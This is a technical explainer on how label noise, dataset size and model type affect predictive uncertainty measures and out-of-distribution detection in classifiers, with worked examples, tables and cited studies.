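# Predictive uncertainty under distribution shift in models trained on noisy data

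## What predictive spread is and what it is asked to detect

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into a fixed list of classes. For each input, it normally gives a probability for every class, and the probability may be almost entirely on one class or spread over several. Predictive spread is any measure of how dispersed a prediction is, such as the entropy or variance of the probabilities, or the disagreement among several models trained for the same task. Engineers treat a wide spread as a sign that the input is probably unlike the training data and that a person should look at it before anyone acts on the prediction.

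Noise in the training data weakens this reasoning. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of clothes into 14 categories, and its training pictures come from shopping websites, with about 38 percent of them labelled wrongly. If it is given a photograph of a plate of food, its confidence, meaning the highest of its class probabilities, ought to be low because no category fits. But its confidence is also low on many ordinary garments. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, measured this overlap on 396 image classifiers. Some were trained on this clothing collection and others on small photographs of everyday things, and most had real or artificial errors in their training labels. They tested whether confidence could separate familiar pictures that the classifier got wrong from pictures in unrelated datasets, and the median result was about chance. Confidence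 was much better at separating the unrelated pictures from familiar ones that the classifier got right, so the problem comes from the pictures it gets wrong, and bad labels produce more of those.

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. ID errors are ID test inputs that the model misclassifies.

### Putting a number on spread

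The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible outcomes for one input. Its entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability and reaches its maximum when all classes are equally likely. For a three-class prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.36, 0.46 and 0.33, so the entropy is about 1.16 bits. The maximum for three classes is 1.58 bits.

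Classes are not numbers, so variance is computed on one variable per class, which equals 1 if that class is the true one and 0 otherwise. If the class has predicted probability p, the variance of its variable is p(1 − p), and the sum over the classes measures the spread. The same prediction gives 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.46. A cruder measure is one minus the highest probability, which *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists next to entropy.

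| Class probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Summed variance | 1 − highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The measures rank these three predictions in the same order, but they can rank others differently. A prediction of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has a lower entropy than one of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 (0.97 bits against 1.18) but a slightly higher variance (0.48 against 0.465). So saying that "uncertainty went up" means little unless the reader knows which measure increased.

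### Noise and ignorance

A prediction can be spread out for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part attributed to noise or ambiguity in the data, as when a photograph is too blurred to show whether a garment is a shirt or a blouse. It would remain even if we knew the right model. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from not knowing which model is right, and more training data can in principle reduce it.

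The standard way to split the two starts from a collection of plausible models instead of a single one. Write x for the input, D for the training data, y for the label and w for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Then

H(y | x, D) = E_w[ H(y | x, w) ] + I(y; w | x, D)

The left side is total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, which practitioners read as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term is the mutual information between label and parameters, which they read as epistemic uncertainty. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes this term as how far the predictions would move if one learned which parameters were correct. With a finite ensemble, one computes it by subtracting the average of the members' entropies from the entropy of the average prediction.

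Two ensembles of ten models, each choosing between two classes, show what the split does. In ensemble A every member gives 0.5 and 0.5. In ensemble B five members give 0.99 and 0.01, and the other five give 0.01 and 0.99. The average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. The members tell them apart:

| | Total | Aleatoric (average member entropy) | Epistemic (mutual information) |
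|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A: all members at 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ensemble B: confident contradiction | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Ensemble A resembles the blurred shirt, while Ensemble B resembles an input for which training left the answer open, so each model reached its own. A detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag B but not A, and total entropy cannot distinguish them. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) trace this to the formula for total entropy, which depends on the models only through their average prediction.

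Variance splits the same way when the prediction is a number. Each member predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances counts as aleatoric, and the variance of the means counts as epistemic. Two members that both forecast 10 with variance 5 have a total variance of 5, all of it aleatoric. If they instead forecast 8 and 12, each with variance 1, the total is still 5, but 4 of it is epistemic.

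The algebra is exact, but the two terms may not track noise and ignorance in real networks. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* that the terms mostly rose and fell together.

### Where the spread comes from

Three common methods produce a spread, and they require very different amounts of computation. One of them, the deep ensemble, consists of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks usually reach different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. For a new input, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' predictions, and the spread is how much those predictions differ.

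Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with one network. During training, dropout switches off a random part of the network's units at each step. If one leaves it on after training and runs the same input through, say, 50 times, the 50 answers differ a little, as the answers from an ensemble would. But they are all variations on one solution, so the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data, according to Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

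The spread that takes the least computation is the one an ordinary classifier already provides. Its last step, the softmax, turns the network's raw scores (logits) into positive numbers that add up to one, and the entropy of those numbers measures total uncertainty. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between models, is zero for every input because there is only one model. Many post-hoc detectors, scores that engineers compute from a trained model to flag OOD inputs, start from this softmax or the logits behind it.

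### How inputs change and how labels go wrong

"Unlike the training data" covers several situations. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts them by which part of the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y changes:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The photographs get blurrier or the backgrounds change, but a shirt is still a shirt.
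- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Winter comes and the share of coats goes up, though coats look as they always did.
- Concept shift: P(Y | X) changes, possibly with no change in the inputs. The shop redraws its categories, and the same photograph now belongs under another heading.

The plate of food fits none of these well, because its true class is missing from the list. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call this a semantic shift in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, while other authors speak of new classes. Most OOD detection benchmarks test this kind of shift. A model has no correct answer available in this case, whereas under covariate shift it may well still be right.

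Label noise, or wrong labels in the training data, also comes in three kinds. Uniform noise flips every label with the same probability. Class-dependent noise has a rate for each class, so annotators might often confuse sweaters with cardigans but rarely mislabel socks. Instance-dependent noise also varies with the individual picture, so a cardigan seen from behind is more likely to be mislabeled than one seen from the front. Real annotation errors are mostly instance-dependent, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out, while uniform noise is the easiest to simulate. The difference matters for spread because only uniform noise makes all the training labels equally unreliable.

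### How researchers score an alarm

The usual metric for a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. A detector that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average. Suppose three ID images have entropies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 bits, and two OOD images have 0.6 and 1.2. The OOD image has the higher entropy in five of the six ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

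An uncertainty score with a high AUROC can still rank some inputs wrongly. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout on handwritten digits and then gave it small pictures of clothes. Entropy separated the digits from the clothes with an AUROC of 0.97, but some of the clothes had very low entropy and some malformed digits had high entropy.

FPR95 is the share of negatives flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the positives. In one test in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, by Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a classifier whose training labels were 20 percent noisy reached an AUROC of 0.913 against images from a closely related dataset, but its FPR95 was 35.8 percent. OOD images were the positive class, so a threshold that caught 95 percent of them would also have flagged more than a third of the in-distribution images.

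Studies differ on which class counts as positive; Humblot-Renaux and colleagues use ID. Swapping the classes does not change the AUROC as long as the score's direction is also reversed, but it does change FPR95. With ID as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95 percent of ID inputs.

Calibration is a different property. A classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence s, a fraction s is correct. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) describes the usual measure, expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If 100 predictions have confidence 0.8 and 70 of them are right, while another 100 have confidence 0.6 and 60 are right, the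 gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the error is 0.05.

A well-calibrated model can still be bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the usual calibration test uses only in-distribution inputs. Suppose half of a classifier's ordinary inputs are easy (confidence 0.95, right 95 percent of the time) and half are hard (confidence 0.6, right 60 percent of the time). Its calibration error is zero, whatever confidence it assigns to unfamiliar inputs. If it assigns them all 0.6, low confidence detects them with an AUROC of 0.75, because their confidence is lower than that of the easy inputs and equal to that of the hard ones. If it assigns them all 0.95, the AUROC is 0.25, which is worse than chance.

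Fixing a model's calibration does not fix its detection of foreign inputs either. Temperature scaling, a standard fix, divides all the logits by one number that engineers choose on held-out data. With two classes, this does not change the ranking of inputs by confidence, so it does not change the AUROC, which depends only on that ranking. With more classes, the ranking can shift somewhat, but the method still adds no information about whether an input is foreign. Gillis and Trappenberg make the general point that such corrections adjust the scale of confidence on familiar data and do not make a model better at recognising what it was not trained for.

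### Three jobs for one number

People use predictive spread to predict which answers are wrong, to detect unfamiliar kinds of input, and to detect changes in the population of inputs. These uses are easy to confuse.

Detecting novelty differs from predicting errors, because a model can classify a novel input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears. The classifier may correctly label an ape of a breed missing from the training data, yet mistake a familiar kind of ape in an awkward pose for a bear. Flagging the second picture would catch an error, but the usual OOD benchmark counts it as a false alarm because the ape is not novel. Jaeger and colleagues object to this because most papers on OOD detection say their purpose is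 to catch errors, then test something else.

Li and colleagues apply the same distinction to novel inputs. Spread in a classifier's output reflects uncertainty about which known label fits, not whether the input belongs with the training data at all. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane shares the features the network used to tell dogs from cats. Success at one detection task is also weak evidence of success at another. On medical images, *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that methods known to improve OOD detection or calibration did not reliably improve the detection of errors on familiar inputs, and none consistently beat plain softmax confidence.

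Detecting a change in the population means judging many inputs together, since each may look ordinary on its own. Suppose that 10 percent of a clinic's scans are hard, with a predictive entropy of 1 bit, and the rest are easy, at 0.1 bits. The average is 0.19 bits. If the share of hard scans rises to 30 percent, the average nearly doubles to 0.37 bits, even though every scan is of a kind that the training data contained. An alarm that checks each scan separately would not detect anything new.

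Both can fail to detect concept shift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates it by permuting the class labels and leaving the images unchanged. A fixed model returns the same output for the same image, so its entropy, variance and ensemble disagreement do not change, even if most of its answers are now wrong. Detecting the change requires comparing predictions with new outcomes.

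## How noise and large datasets can hide an unfamiliar input: the arithmetic

Total uncertainty is a sum of two parts, and a large first part can hide a change in the second. When the prediction is a number, the sum is the law of total variance, which *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) applies to a collection of models in this form:

Var[y | x] = E_w[σ_w²(x)] + Var_w[μ_w(x)]

Here μ_w(x) and σ_w²(x) are the mean and noise variance that model w predicts. The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. To see why, note that the deviation of y from the overall mean is its deviation from one model's mean plus that mean's deviation from the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the two terms, and the cross term drops out because the noise averages to zero around each model's mean.

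If the noise has standard deviation σ and the models' means have standard deviation d, the total standard deviation is √(σ² + d²). Suppose d is 0.5 on an OOD input and practically zero on ordinary inputs.

| Noise σ | Total on ordinary inputs | Total on the OOD input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.06 | 1.03 |

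The models disagree equally in every row, but their disagreement increases the total fivefold when the noise is 0.1 and by only 12 percent when the noise is 1. When d is much smaller than σ, the relative increase is about d²/(2σ²), so doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter.

The first term can be large even when nothing is random. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) covers networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations. A simulation always gives the same output for the same input, but the fitted "noise" variance is not zero because the network cannot reproduce every feature of the output. A model that is too simple for its task can therefore hide an OOD input, as noisy data can.

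The table assumes that the disagreement stays at 0.5 at every noise level. The regression examples below show that this is true of only some models.

### Entropy has a ceiling

Unlike variance, which has no upper limit, the entropy of a prediction over ten classes cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Label noise raises the entropy of predictions on ordinary inputs towards this limit.

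If 40 percent of labels are wrong and each wrong label is drawn uniformly from the other nine classes, a clear photograph of a shirt has the label "shirt" with probability 0.6 and each other label with probability 0.044. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly has an entropy of 1.55 nats on the photograph. The maximum for ten classes is 2.30 nats, so an unfamiliar input can raise the entropy by at most 0.75 nats, compared with 2.30 when the labels are clean. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) replaces the correct label with a randomly selected one. If that selection can return the correct label, the entropy on the photograph is 1.44 nats.

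Few OOD inputs reach the ceiling. For example, a classifier trained on clean labels might give an OOD input a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes. We assume that label noise changes this prediction in the same way as any other.

| Noise rate | Entropy of an ordinary input | Room below the ceiling | Entropy of the OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.94 | 1.36 | 1.41 |
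| 40% | 1.55 | 0.75 | 1.84 |
| 60% | 1.99 | 0.31 | 2.12 |

The gap between the two inputs falls from 0.69 nats to less than 0.3 at a noise rate of 40 percent. The example assumes that every ordinary photograph unambiguously shows its class, so all the entropy on ordinary inputs comes from bad labels.

### Why a narrower gap need not hurt detection

Noise does not necessarily make an OOD input harder to detect, because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. In the first table the OOD input has the larger total in every row, so a detector that used the exact totals would have an AUROC of 1 even with noise of 2.

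When the noise is the same for all inputs, total variance differs between inputs only because the epistemic part does, so ranking inputs by total variance is the same as ranking them by disagreement. The experiments in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* use such a constant noise term.

Uniform label noise has a similar property. At a rate of 40 percent, it turns a class probability p into 0.044 + 0.556p. A higher p always gives a higher result, so ranking inputs by their highest class probability gives the same order as with clean labels. A fixed threshold, however, stops working. For example, an alarm that goes off at a standard deviation of 0.3 is sensible when the noise is 0.1 but goes off on every input when the noise is 1. An engineer can fix this by resetting the threshold on held-out ordinary data.

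AUROC falls only if the scores of ID and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose that both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means m₀ (ID) and m₁ (OOD) and standard deviations s₀ and s₁. Draw one input from each set and subtract the ID score from the OOD score. The difference is also normal, with mean m₁ − m₀ and variance s₀² + s₁². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUROC = Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₀² + s₁²) )

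where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Adding a constant to every score leaves m₁ − m₀ unchanged, and the constant disappears. The next table keeps the means one unit apart and widens both distributions. OOD is the positive class for FPR95.

| Standard deviation of both score distributions | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.998 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 36% |
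| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 87% |

The second row is close to what Mao and colleagues measured for a classifier with 20 percent noisy labels. The formula is only a guide, because real scores are rarely normal: entropy cannot be negative and often clusters near zero. But it does show that noise causes harm only if it brings the means closer together relative to the widths or makes the distributions wider.

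### Where the overlap comes from

One cause is noise that varies from input to input, which Valdenegro-Toro calls heteroscedastic. Instance-dependent label noise is heteroscedastic because annotators disagree more about some examples than others, as *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) points out.

Suppose that half of the ordinary inputs have noise of 0.1 and the other half have noise of 1. OOD inputs have a disagreement of 0.5 as before, and the model assigns them noise of 0.1, so their total is 0.51. This is above the total for the low-noise half of the ordinary inputs and below the total for the high-noise half, so the AUROC is 0.5. If all inputs had noise of 1, the data would be noisier on average but the AUROC would be 1, so the unevenness of the noise is what lowers it. If the OOD inputs have the same mixture of noise levels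 as the ordinary ones, the AUROC is 0.75. Disagreement alone would separate OOD inputs from ordinary ones perfectly in all three cases.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that aleatoric uncertainty is undefined for an input that the data distribution never produces, because no distribution of labels exists there. Any noise level a network assigns to such an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an extrapolation. They also built Dirty-MNIST, a dataset that adds ambiguous handwritten digits, each with several plausible labels, to the usual clear ones. The entropy of a single network's softmax separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but it could take almost any value on pictures of clothes, so the values for clothes overlapped with those for digits. They argue that standard benchmarks hide this problem because curators removed most of the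 ambiguous examples.

Ordinary photographs can be ambiguous even when they are labelled correctly. Li and colleagues selected the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for which human annotators had accepted more than one label. Scores based on the classifier's output separated these pictures from OOD pictures with an AUROC of about 0.6.

The other cause of overlap is estimation error. A model estimates its variances from data, and the error of a variance estimate grows with the variance. For normal data, an estimate from k observations has a relative standard error of √(2/(k − 1)), or about 20 percent for k = 50. If the model's total variance for each input is off by that much, then with noise of 0.1 the variances are 0.01 ± 0.002 on ordinary inputs and 0.26 ± 0.05 on OOD inputs, which almost never overlap. With noise of 1, they are 1 ± 0.2 and 1.25 ± 0.25. The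 gap is still 0.25, but the formula gives an AUROC of 0.78. Constant noise therefore weakens detection when the model has to estimate it separately for each input.

Label noise has the same effect. If a network estimated class frequencies by averaging the labels of 25 similar training pictures, clean labels would all agree and the estimate would have no scatter. If 40 percent of the labels were wrong, the estimated frequency of the correct class would be 0.6, with a standard error of 0.10. With unlimited data, uniform noise would not change the ranking by confidence, but with a finite dataset it widens the distribution of ID scores.

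Measuring disagreement directly avoids the noise term but not the estimation error. A variance computed from the means of five ensemble members has a relative standard error of about 71 percent by the same formula. Determining how much AUROC trained networks actually lose requires the experiments with noisy labels.

### More data, less spread: linear regression

The disagreement of 0.5 was an assumption. In linear regression one can derive it, and the result changes the part that noise plays.

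Let y = θ₀ + θ₁x + noise, with noise variance σ². A flat prior means that before seeing the data one prefers no line to any other. After n observations, the remaining uncertainty about the line comes entirely from the noise in those observations, and the variance of the line's height at x is σ²h(x), where

h(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

A new observation at x also has its own noise, so the predictive variance is σ²(1 + h(x)), where h(x) is called the leverage. For a training point, the leverage measures how far the fitted value moves when the observed value moves by one unit (Plummer, 2025, *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*). If x lies z standard deviations from the mean of the training inputs, the leverage simplifies to h = (1 + z²)/n. At five standard deviations, it is 26/n.

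| Training observations n | Leverage at z = 5 | Predictive standard deviation above the noise, z = 5 | Same, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 1 | 41% | 3.8% |
| 260 | 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| 2600 | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.04% |

With 26 observations, the total standard deviation is clearly larger at the remote input than at an ordinary one. With 2600, the two are almost the same, even if none of the added observations are near the remote input.

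The noise level does not appear in the table because it does not change the ratios. Doubling σ doubles the predictive standard deviation at every input, since noisier data also leave the line less certain. In this model, then, the number of observations masks the remote input, and the noise level has no effect on the masking. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), an engineering tutorial, states that the noise variance has nothing to do with epistemic uncertainty. That is true of its formula, which takes the variances of the parameters as given, but those variances come from fitting noisy data and are proportional to σ² under a flat prior.

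Leverage itself keeps its contrast. At z = 5 it is 13 times as high as at z = 1 for any n, so a score that used only the epistemic part would rank the remote input just as clearly with 2600 observations as with 26. Total variance is the fragile score. At n = 2600 the remote input raises it by 1 percent, and if the noise variance differs by 1 percent between inputs, that is enough to cover the rise. (An average over many such inputs could still reveal it.)

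Plummer suggests a generalisation of leverage, the Bayesian hat-value, as a possible way to detect inputs from new classes. One draws two sets of parameters from those the data leave plausible and measures how far apart their predictions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The hat-value is the average over many such draws. For the straight line with a flat prior, it equals h(x) exactly, because the noise cancels. Plummer raises the possibility of a cut-off above which a classifier would refuse to answer. This cut-off would have to fall as the dataset grows, since the table shows that a cut-off of 0.5 would catch the remote input at n = 26 but miss it at n = 2600.

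This calculation assumes that the relation is a straight line everywhere. If it is, the small spread at z = 5 is justified, because 2600 observations fix the line well even far away. But if the relation bends just beyond the training data, the prediction may be badly wrong and the spread will still be 0.5 percent above the noise, because the formula depends only on the noise and the positions of the inputs.

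*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) considers a case in which only two functions are possible, they differ at every input, and data from a limited region follow one of them. The data soon rule out the other function, and epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including in regions without any data. As an illustration, suppose the functions are one unit apart and the noise has standard deviation σ. Each observation then adds on average 1/(2σ²) to the log odds in favour of the true function. With σ = 1, twenty observations typically give odds of about 22,000 to 1. With σ = 3, they give odds of only about 3 to 1, but more data would still eliminate the uncertainty.

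Something similar happens in a classifier when only the last layer's parameters are treated as uncertain. Li and colleagues fitted an approximate distribution over these parameters to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks from a trained network's features. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection worsened, approaching that of a single fixed model. They argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as being OOD, because with infinite data it would vanish for every input, yet OOD inputs would still exist.

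### A local kernel reverses the pattern

In a straight-line model, the training data provide information about the function at every other input, whereas in a Gaussian process with a local kernel they do so only at nearby inputs. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The usual local kernel, the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, is τ² exp(−|x − x′|²/2ℓ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the function's value at any input before any data are seen, and ℓ is the distance over which values are closely related.

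After training, the epistemic variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where k (without arguments) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and K holds those between the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance τ², and the second is what the data have taught about x. The kernel value is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ (for τ = 1), 0.011 at 3ℓ and 0.000004 at 5ℓ. A training point can therefore lower the variance at x only if it is close, as *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) stresses. Far from all training data, the second term vanishes and the variance returns to τ², however many observations there are elsewhere.

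The predictive standard deviation at such an input is √(σ² + τ²), which is the sum from the start of the section with disagreement fixed at τ. Here noise does mask the input. The two models respond to noise and data in opposite ways. The table gives the predictive standard deviation at a remote input divided by the noise standard deviation σ, with τ = 1.

| | n = 26, σ = 0.1 | n = 26, σ = 1 | n = 2600, σ = 0.1 | n = 2600, σ = 1 |
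|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, flat prior, z = 5 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Gaussian process, local kernel, far from all data | 10.05 | 1.41 | 10.05 | 1.41 |

The Gaussian process row assumes that the remote input is several multiples of ℓ away from every training point, and that τ and ℓ are known. In practice, practitioners usually estimate both from the same noisy data.

More data can even help a model of this kind detect unfamiliar inputs, because it lowers epistemic uncertainty on ordinary inputs and leaves it high on unfamiliar ones. Some experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew but rose considerably on images from a different dataset, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. *An out-of-distribution discriminator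 based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) compared familiar images with ImageNet photographs and with corrupted copies of the familiar images. The gap in epistemic uncertainty between the familiar images and the other two sets widened as the training set grew.

This behaviour is not guaranteed, though. D'Angelo and Henning examined the kernels that correspond to infinitely wide networks with ReLU units, the most common type. The prior variance of these kernels is not constant, and they found no sign that the kernel value tracks the distance between two inputs, so the argument for the RBF kernel does not apply. Whether a network behaves more like the line or the local kernel depends on its architecture and prior, and you cannot tell which from how well it fits the training data.

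### When the network memorises the wrong labels

The calculations for classifiers assumed that the network learns how often labels are wrong. It may instead learn the wrong labels themselves.

The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label in the training data. If the same photograph appeared 100 times, with the correct label 60 times and other labels 40 times, the average loss would be lowest when the predicted probabilities matched these frequencies, and their entropy would again be about 1.55 nats. But a photograph normally appears once, with one label, so the loss on it is lowest at p = 1, even if the label is wrong. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) derives this for an idealised dataset with exactly one noisy label for every possible input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023)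 similarly explains that minimising cross-entropy gives the true label frequencies when data is unlimited, but can make a sufficiently flexible network extremely overconfident when data is finite.

The effect of this on new inputs is less obvious, since the network has not memorised labels for them. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled 30 percent of the cats in a dataset as objects, then trained a network to tell animals from objects until it fitted every training label. On new pictures it called roughly 30 percent of cats objects and made few additional errors on other animals. It behaved as if it drew each cat's label at random from the noisy distribution, although always answering "animal" for cats would have been more accurate. In preliminary experiments, networks retrained on fresh noisy data gave the same picture the wrong label about as often as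 the noise rate.

Suppose that each ensemble member is fully confident in a label drawn independently from the noisy distribution, with 40 percent noise over ten classes. This moves the noise from one term of the entropy split to the other. Suppose also that, on an OOD input, each member picks one of the ten classes at random.

| | Average member entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
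| Ordinary input, members learned the noise rate | 1.55 | 0 |
| Ordinary input, members memorised the labels | 0 | 1.55 |
| OOD input, members memorised the labels | 0 | 2.30 |

*JUCAL* (2026) pictures each three-class prediction as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one class. Memorisation pushes the ensemble members' predictions to different corners, even on familiar inputs. The usual remedy for noise, ignoring the aleatoric term and watching only the mutual information, then fails because this epistemic term is already 1.55 nats out of a possible 2.30 on an ordinary input.

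Real ensembles are small, which makes the overlap worse. With five such members, all five agree on only 8 percent of ordinary inputs. Scoring each input by the entropy of the five votes gives an AUROC of 0.85, whereas with clean labels and unanimous members it would be practically 1. The example is deliberately harsh. It assumes independent draws, although the members of a deep ensemble usually train on the same wrong labels. It also assumes full confidence, but Nakkiran and Bansal studied only the chosen classes and not the probabilities behind them.

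A single network that memorises keeps its entropy low on ordinary inputs, so the ceiling no longer matters, but it makes many of its errors with high confidence. Its entropy on OOD inputs is also unpredictable. Mukhoti and colleagues found that different networks trained on the same data could have low, high or intermediate entropy on the same OOD input.

How much a network memorises depends on how it is trained. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained simple networks with two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. With stochastic gradient descent, networks took a median of 18 passes through the data to fit all their training labels when the labels were clean, and 113 to 122 when they were noisy. With Adam at a constant learning rate, no network fitted all the noisy labels. Stopping early therefore tends to prevent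 memorisation. Nakkiran and Bansal found that a network stopped early also reproduced less of the noise on new pictures.

Separately trained networks also begin to disagree more at about this stage. *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks* (2022) found that agreement between them began to fall when overfitting set in, with test error rising while training error still fell. The paper hypothesises that memorised wrong labels cause both the fall in agreement and the rise in test error, as would be expected if noise were moving into the disagreement term.

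But memorising wrong labels does not always spoil predictions elsewhere. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled cats and dogs plus 1,400 automobiles with random labels. Small or shallow networks became worse at classifying new cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles' labels. Large, deep networks reached their best test error after they had fitted every random label. This is compatible with the result for the relabelled cats, since a network that can recognise automobiles can confine the damage to them. The relabelled-cats result is harder to reconcile with their control experiment, in which the random labels fell on cats and dogs and the larger networks still showed little deterioration. Both studies measured errors, so neither shows what happens to the spread.

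*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) directly tested how label noise affects confidence by adding wrong labels to a classifier's training data. With clean data, mean confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy. With 10, 20 and 40 percent uniform noise, it was 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below. A model that learned the noise rate perfectly and still always chose the correct class would be 10, 20 and 40 points below, and one that memorised everything would not be underconfident at all. The classifier was in between, somewhat nearer to the first. Each noise level had only one training run, and part of the drop in confidence may come from the calibration step, which used data with the same wrong labels.

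## Mathematical results on what disagreement between models measures

Disagreement between separately trained models can signal an unfamiliar input only if it reflects what the training data leave undetermined. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that disagreement can fail to reflect this in two opposite ways. Young also argues that the usual account of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent even before any model is trained. Textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove, while practitioners measure it as mutual information, and in one small example the two give opposite results.

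### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

In the example, the input X is either 0 or 1, and a fair coin flip sets a hidden bit J in advance. Each label at X = 0 is a new coin flip, independent of J, while every label at X = 1 equals J. All the training data lie at X = 0, and the task is to predict a label at X = 1. This is a simplified, extreme version of a drug trial that enrols only adults, when data on adults give no information about how children will react.

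The training labels have the same distribution whether J is 0 or 1, so by Bayes' rule the probability that J = 1 stays at one half however many labels there are. The label at X = 1 is J itself, so its total uncertainty is the entropy of a fair coin, log 2 or 0.693 nats. Knowing J determines the label, so the aleatoric part is zero and all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A single label from X = 1 reveals J and brings the uncertainty to zero.

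All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the usual measure, but it does not meet the usual definition, because more training data never reduces it. Calling it aleatoric would also be wrong, since one observation removes it.

"Reducible" could instead mean reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data from the same source. Young accepts this reading and splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from another source can remove. But many systems assume that more data from the same source will help. For instance, some active-learning systems, which choose the examples that people label next, respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual distribution, which here would waste the whole labeling budget.

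The result is exact only if the training data contain no examples from X = 1. Suppose labels there equal J 90 percent of the time. The epistemic uncertainty then starts at 0.368 nats and falls on average to 0.146 after one label from X = 1 and 0.083 after two. If one training input in 10,000 comes from X = 1, the average uncertainty is about 0.27 nats with 5,000 training examples and about 0.03 with 50,000. Ordinary training data therefore help eventually, but the amount needed is inversely proportional to the share of inputs from X = 1.

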